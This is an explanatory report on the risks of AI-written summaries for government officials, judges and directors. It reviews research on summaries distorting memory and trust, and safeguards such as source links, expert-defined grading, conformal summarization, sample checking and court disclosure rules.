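Experiments suggest that summaries can change what people remember and choose, though the experiments used much simpler tasks than an asylum decision or a ministerial submission. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (September 2026) found that misleading summaries could alter people's memory of a video. This matters for a caseworker who conducts an interview and later reads the summary to refresh their memory. People who were in the room are normally better able to catch mistakes in a summary, but less so if reading it changes what they remember.

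The finding applies less directly to a minister or director who has never seen the source document. They have no memory of it for the summary to distort, so they would learn the wrong version from the start. A caseworker can also check the transcript if they still have doubts after the summary has altered their memory.

Alessa and colleagues found that AI summaries of product reviews changed what people chose to buy. Shoppers, like ministers, lack direct knowledge and depend on the text. But a shopper risks little, has no duty to read the reviews and usually decides alone, while a minister has advisers who can object. The finding makes it more plausible that the decision flips Lee and colleagues measured with language models would also occur in people, but it does not show how often they would occur among officials or executives.

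In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied trust using 69 participants with expertise in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. The participants read three versions of research paper abstracts: the original, one written by a model from the full paper, and the original edited by the model. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers told some participants how much the model had contributed to each version, and the rest had to guess.

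The participants could not reliably tell which abstracts the model had written or edited, although they were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those written entirely by the model lowest. Their beliefs about who wrote an abstract also affected their ratings, and they tended to prefer abstracts they thought a person had written.

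These ratings measure how trustworthy an abstract seemed, not whether it deserved trust. The participants were also reading about their own field, whereas ministers and directors often read about unfamiliar subjects and probably have even less basis for judging what they read.

The edited abstracts are probably the closest match to ordinary office work, where an official writes a summary and asks a model to improve it. If readers trust the polished version more, they may check less carefully for mistakes the model introduced. Belem and colleagues found that most small models tend to make claims firmer, so a polished draft could be more trusted but less faithful than the official's own.

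Telling readers that AI wrote a summary might make them more careful, but it does not help them identify which summaries are faulty. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in the people and organizations that used it. If every summary has the same label, a minister will doubt the one that reports the chief engineer's dissent as much as the one that omits it.

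## What safeguards achieve

Better instructions help somewhat. Asking a model to preserve the source's level of certainty removed its tendency to make claims firmer. For company filings, asking for caveats and checking competing summaries against the source reduced the rate at which summaries changed a decision from about a third to a fifth. An office can also make summaries easier to check, limit what the software may delete, test a sample or write rules for its staff. These measures all work better on false statements than on omissions.

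### Links from each claim to its passage

Climate Policy Radar, a non-profit that runs a database of climate laws and policies, built an early tool of this kind for policy documents. The documents averaged 80 pages, and the tool answered questions about one at a time. *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents* (Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool displayed each claim beside the passage it cited and highlighted the most relevant words. It also ran three automatic faithfulness checks on every answer. If an answer failed one check, the reader was supposed to examine it closely, and failing two or more indicated a serious problem.

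Juhasz and colleagues chose this layout because they expected many readers to ignore links that took effort to use. They did not report how often people used their links, but other studies suggest that good links help the people who use them. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked individual phrases in a summary to the source. In its usability test, readers answered questions faster and more accurately with the links, especially when the summary contained invented content, though the test covered only one kind of text. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the supporting facts helped people check AI answers faster, but it also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

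Most people don't follow the links in AI summaries, at least in ordinary web searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, participants clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. Many searches are trivial, so an official responsible for a submission would probably check more often.

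In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, twelve undergraduates used nine chatbots available in mid-2025. They were told to judge whether the answers were accurate, which makes the task a little closer to office work. They used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. However, nothing important depended on the answers, and the questions included simple ones such as why leaves change colour.

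Links may also reassure readers who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because checking exposed faults or because suspicious people were more likely to check.

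Links to source passages don't show readers what a summary left out, and the software can't link to a passage it never found. In tests by Juhasz and colleagues, the best search method returned only about 48% of the passages that a model judged relevant in its top 20 results.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype that compares a summary with a list of key facts from the testimony and highlights any that the summary omits or misstates. It can't detect the omission of a fact that isn't on the list, although the designers intend to let users add facts.

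Links to sources do not reduce the number of claims someone has to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, with the relevant charts beside the text. They changed only about 8% of the content, but the reviews took as long as before because the physicians still had to verify everything.

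### Expert criteria in the prompt and the grader

An office can have its own experts define a good summary, then use their criteria both to write summaries and to grade them. Climate Policy Radar's *Future sparks* describes how its staff tried this in December 2025:

1. Policy experts labelled existing summaries good or bad and noted their reasons.
2. Staff gave a language model a short set of guidelines based on those labels and had it grade the same summaries.
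3. They compared its grades with the experts' and revised the guidelines where the two differed.
4. They put the resulting criteria into the prompt of a second model, which wrote new summaries.
5. The experts graded these, and the team repeated the process until the experts found the vast majority useful.

The team learned that a good summary depends on the type of document and its audience, so it limited the trial to countries' submissions under three UN environmental conventions. This is a sensible way to convey what readers need, but a useful summary is not necessarily faithful, and the team had not yet finished testing faithfulness.

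Even with clear criteria, results depend heavily on which model does the grading. Juhasz and colleagues (2024) wrote a policy for acceptable answers, which included staying faithful to the source, and tested four models as graders on 1,009 labelled answers, of which 157 broke the policy. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 96% of the violations, but nearly half of its flags were false alarms. Llama 3.1 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about half of the violations. The team chose Gemini because they considered a missed violation worse than a false alarm. These models are now old, but an office would have to make the same trade-off with newer ones.

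Using the same list to instruct the model and grade its summaries can let omissions go unnoticed. Suppose experts ask for the main estimate, its conditions and the quality of the evidence, but forget to ask for dissent. A model summarizing the invented Northgate paragraph could follow the list perfectly and leave out the chief engineer's objection, and the grader would still give the summary full marks. An office could reduce this risk by having someone compare a few summaries with their sources without using the list.

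### Conformal summarization

Conformal summarization keeps the important sentences of a document with a stated probability. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed it from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a limit on future errors. The software deletes less important sentences and keeps the rest word for word, so it can't invent a claim or remove a "may" from a sentence it keeps.

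Suppose an office wants a 90% chance of keeping every important sentence in a risk assessment. It has 19 old assessments to learn from.

1. Officials mark the important sentences in all 19.
2. A model gives every sentence an importance score from 0 to 1.
3. For each assessment, the office records the lowest score of any important sentence. A cutoff at or below that score would have kept them all.
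4. The office sorts the 19 recorded scores. Suppose the three smallest are 0.22, 0.31 and 0.38.
5. It uses the kth smallest as the cutoff, where k = α(n + 1), rounded down. Here α is the acceptable chance of failure and n is the number of old assessments, so k = 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the cutoff is 0.31.
6. In each new assessment, the software keeps every sentence that scores at least 0.31.

This works because, if a new assessment is the same kind of document as the other 19, the score of its lowest-scoring important sentence is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Two of those places are below 0.31, so there is a 10% chance of losing something important.

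The Northgate paragraph could be one of the failures. The scores here are invented, and all four sentences are important.

| Sentence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team estimates about a 15% chance of a long failure. | 0.93 | Kept |
| The estimate assumes a working backup data centre by March. | 0.46 | Kept |
| It is based on two years of records and may be too low. | 0.35 | Kept |
| The chief engineer thinks a failure is more likely than not. | 0.28 | Deleted |

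The method can fail like this one time in ten and still meet its target, and the minister would have no way to tell that this was one of the failures.

An office can also set a looser target, such as keeping at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents. Kuwahara and colleagues tried this on transcripts of earnings calls, using 100 transcripts to set the cutoff score below which the software deletes a sentence. Experts had marked only about 10% of the sentences as important, but the software could delete just 37%, even with the best scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model gave some important sentences low scores, and a cutoff low enough to keep them also kept many unimportant ones. The guarantee holds even with a poor scoring model, but a better model would make the summary shorter.

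Ordinary prompting gave much shorter summaries but was less reliable. When Kuwahara and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to keep a given share of the important information, it did so in only 55% to 70% of summaries. Having the model rewrite the sentences that the conformal method selected worked considerably better, at about the same length. However, the guarantee does not cover the rewriting, which could also change the certainty of a claim.

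The guarantee depends on new documents resembling the old ones. An office that sets its cutoff on routine risk assessments can't assume the cutoff will work for a pandemic plan. The officials who mark the old documents also decide what counts as important, and a finance director might mark different sentences from an engineer. The longest documents in the experiments averaged 216 sentences, so the results don't show whether the method works on a 300-page impact assessment.

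In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used related statistics to add warnings to ordinary AI summaries of medical texts. Their software highlights sentences in the source that seem important and missing from the summary. They set it to miss no more than 15% of the real omissions on average, with 95% confidence. To do this, it had to highlight 26% to 29% of the source in two collections of short documents, and 62% to 72% in three collections of longer ones, which is not much better than asking people to read the original.

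In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, some with software that highlighted possible omissions. The trial used GPT-5 to determine what counted as an omission. Without the highlights, the clinicians found only 50.4% of the omissions, even though they had the source and were looking for missing content. With the highlights, 79.0% of omissions were either found by the clinicians or flagged by the software, and reviews took no longer. The clinicians themselves found 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. An automatic check found that the edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without the highlights, so the trial doesn't show that the highlights led to better summaries.

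### Checking a sample

An office that can't check every summary can check a random sample, but finding no failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 3%, 100 summaries would all pass about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). An office that finds no failures in 100 checks can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. For n checks with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

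The table shows how many checks an office needs to complete without a failure to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. The last column assumes half an hour per check and a 7.5-hour working day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Checks needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 |

Half an hour is an optimistic estimate for checking a summary of a long report, because finding an omission means reading the source. If one summary in a thousand has a serious omission, few offices could do enough random checks to be confident of seeing even one. By the same arithmetic, Bedi and colleagues need at least 19 documents to set up their warnings, because 0.85¹⁹ is the first power of 0.85 below 5%.

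These numbers hold only if the checker notices every failure. If a checker notices only half of them, 100 clean checks rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and every number in the middle column doubles. The clinicians' results without highlights suggest that missed failures are a realistic worry.

An office can find omissions with far fewer checks if it chooses which summaries to check. Suppose one document in ten contains a dissenting opinion, and the model drops the dissent from a tenth of those. Then 1% of all summaries are missing a dissent, and an office would need 299 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If it checks only summaries of documents that contain a dissent, it needs 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Old submissions with known dissents would suit this well, and the office could reuse them whenever its supplier changes the model. However, this method finds only the kinds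 of omission that somebody thought to test for.

Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty when they do find errors. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI tools that write medical notes, a physician reviewed 21 of the 618 errors the audit had identified and agreed with 20 (95%, with a confidence interval of 77% to 99%). The physician also accepted all nine possible errors that the audit had rejected, so the high agreement may partly reflect a tendency to accept whatever was presented. An office can test its own checkers by mixing summaries it knows to be sound with others to which it has added errors.

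### Rules on disclosure and use

Courts have some of the most developed rules, and judges, like ministers, make decisions based on long documents. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federal judiciary, issued AI guidelines in October 2026. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that judges will not typically have to disclose using AI, just as they don't have to disclose help from law clerks or translation software. Courts, however, must be open about which tools they use and be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved them.

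This arrangement lets outsiders question a court's choice of tool, but a lawyer who doesn't know that the judge read an AI summary can't challenge what it left out.

The guidelines also give examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who tracks invented citations in court cases, called this very useful, as quoted by Mach. Salyzyn (2026), in *Summarize This?*, a legal ethics column, credited the council for its thoughtful engagement with AI. Summaries are hard to place on any such list because a judge can use the same summary to find a passage in the evidence or to avoid reading the evidence.

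Quebec's courts took a more restrictive approach in September, stressing that judging must remain a human responsibility (The Canadian Press, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026). The lawyer Dmitry Shniger objected that the courts' rules list prohibitions without telling judges how to use AI properly (Canadian Lawyer, *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do*, 2026). This omission is a practical problem because a judge who wants help with a long file needs to know what kind of help is safe.

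One court that answered a survey by Canadian Lawyer lets its law clerks use the AI summaries on CanLII, a legal database, to navigate a case, but doesn't let them cite the summaries. This should keep clerks from quoting a summary's mistakes directly in their work. It can't help if a clerk reads the summary, wrongly decides that the case is irrelevant and never reads the case itself.

The Australian Institute of Company Directors warns directors against relying on a summary of board papers they haven't read. This is good advice, but a chair can't easily tell who has read the papers.

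Government briefings might not mention that AI was used. In September 2025, the templates for formal briefings at New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had no box for disclosing AI use, according to the department's *Official Information Act request relating to Paerata and the use of AI* (2025). Its policy required staff to "review and validate AI outputs", but a minister reading a briefing could not tell whether they had compared the summary with the whole document or only corrected its wording.

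A briefing template would be more useful to a minister if it named the person who read the full document and had them list any conditions or dissenting views they found, rather than just including a box saying that AI was used. An official could still fill it in carelessly, but a blank entry would at least give the minister a reason to ask about it.
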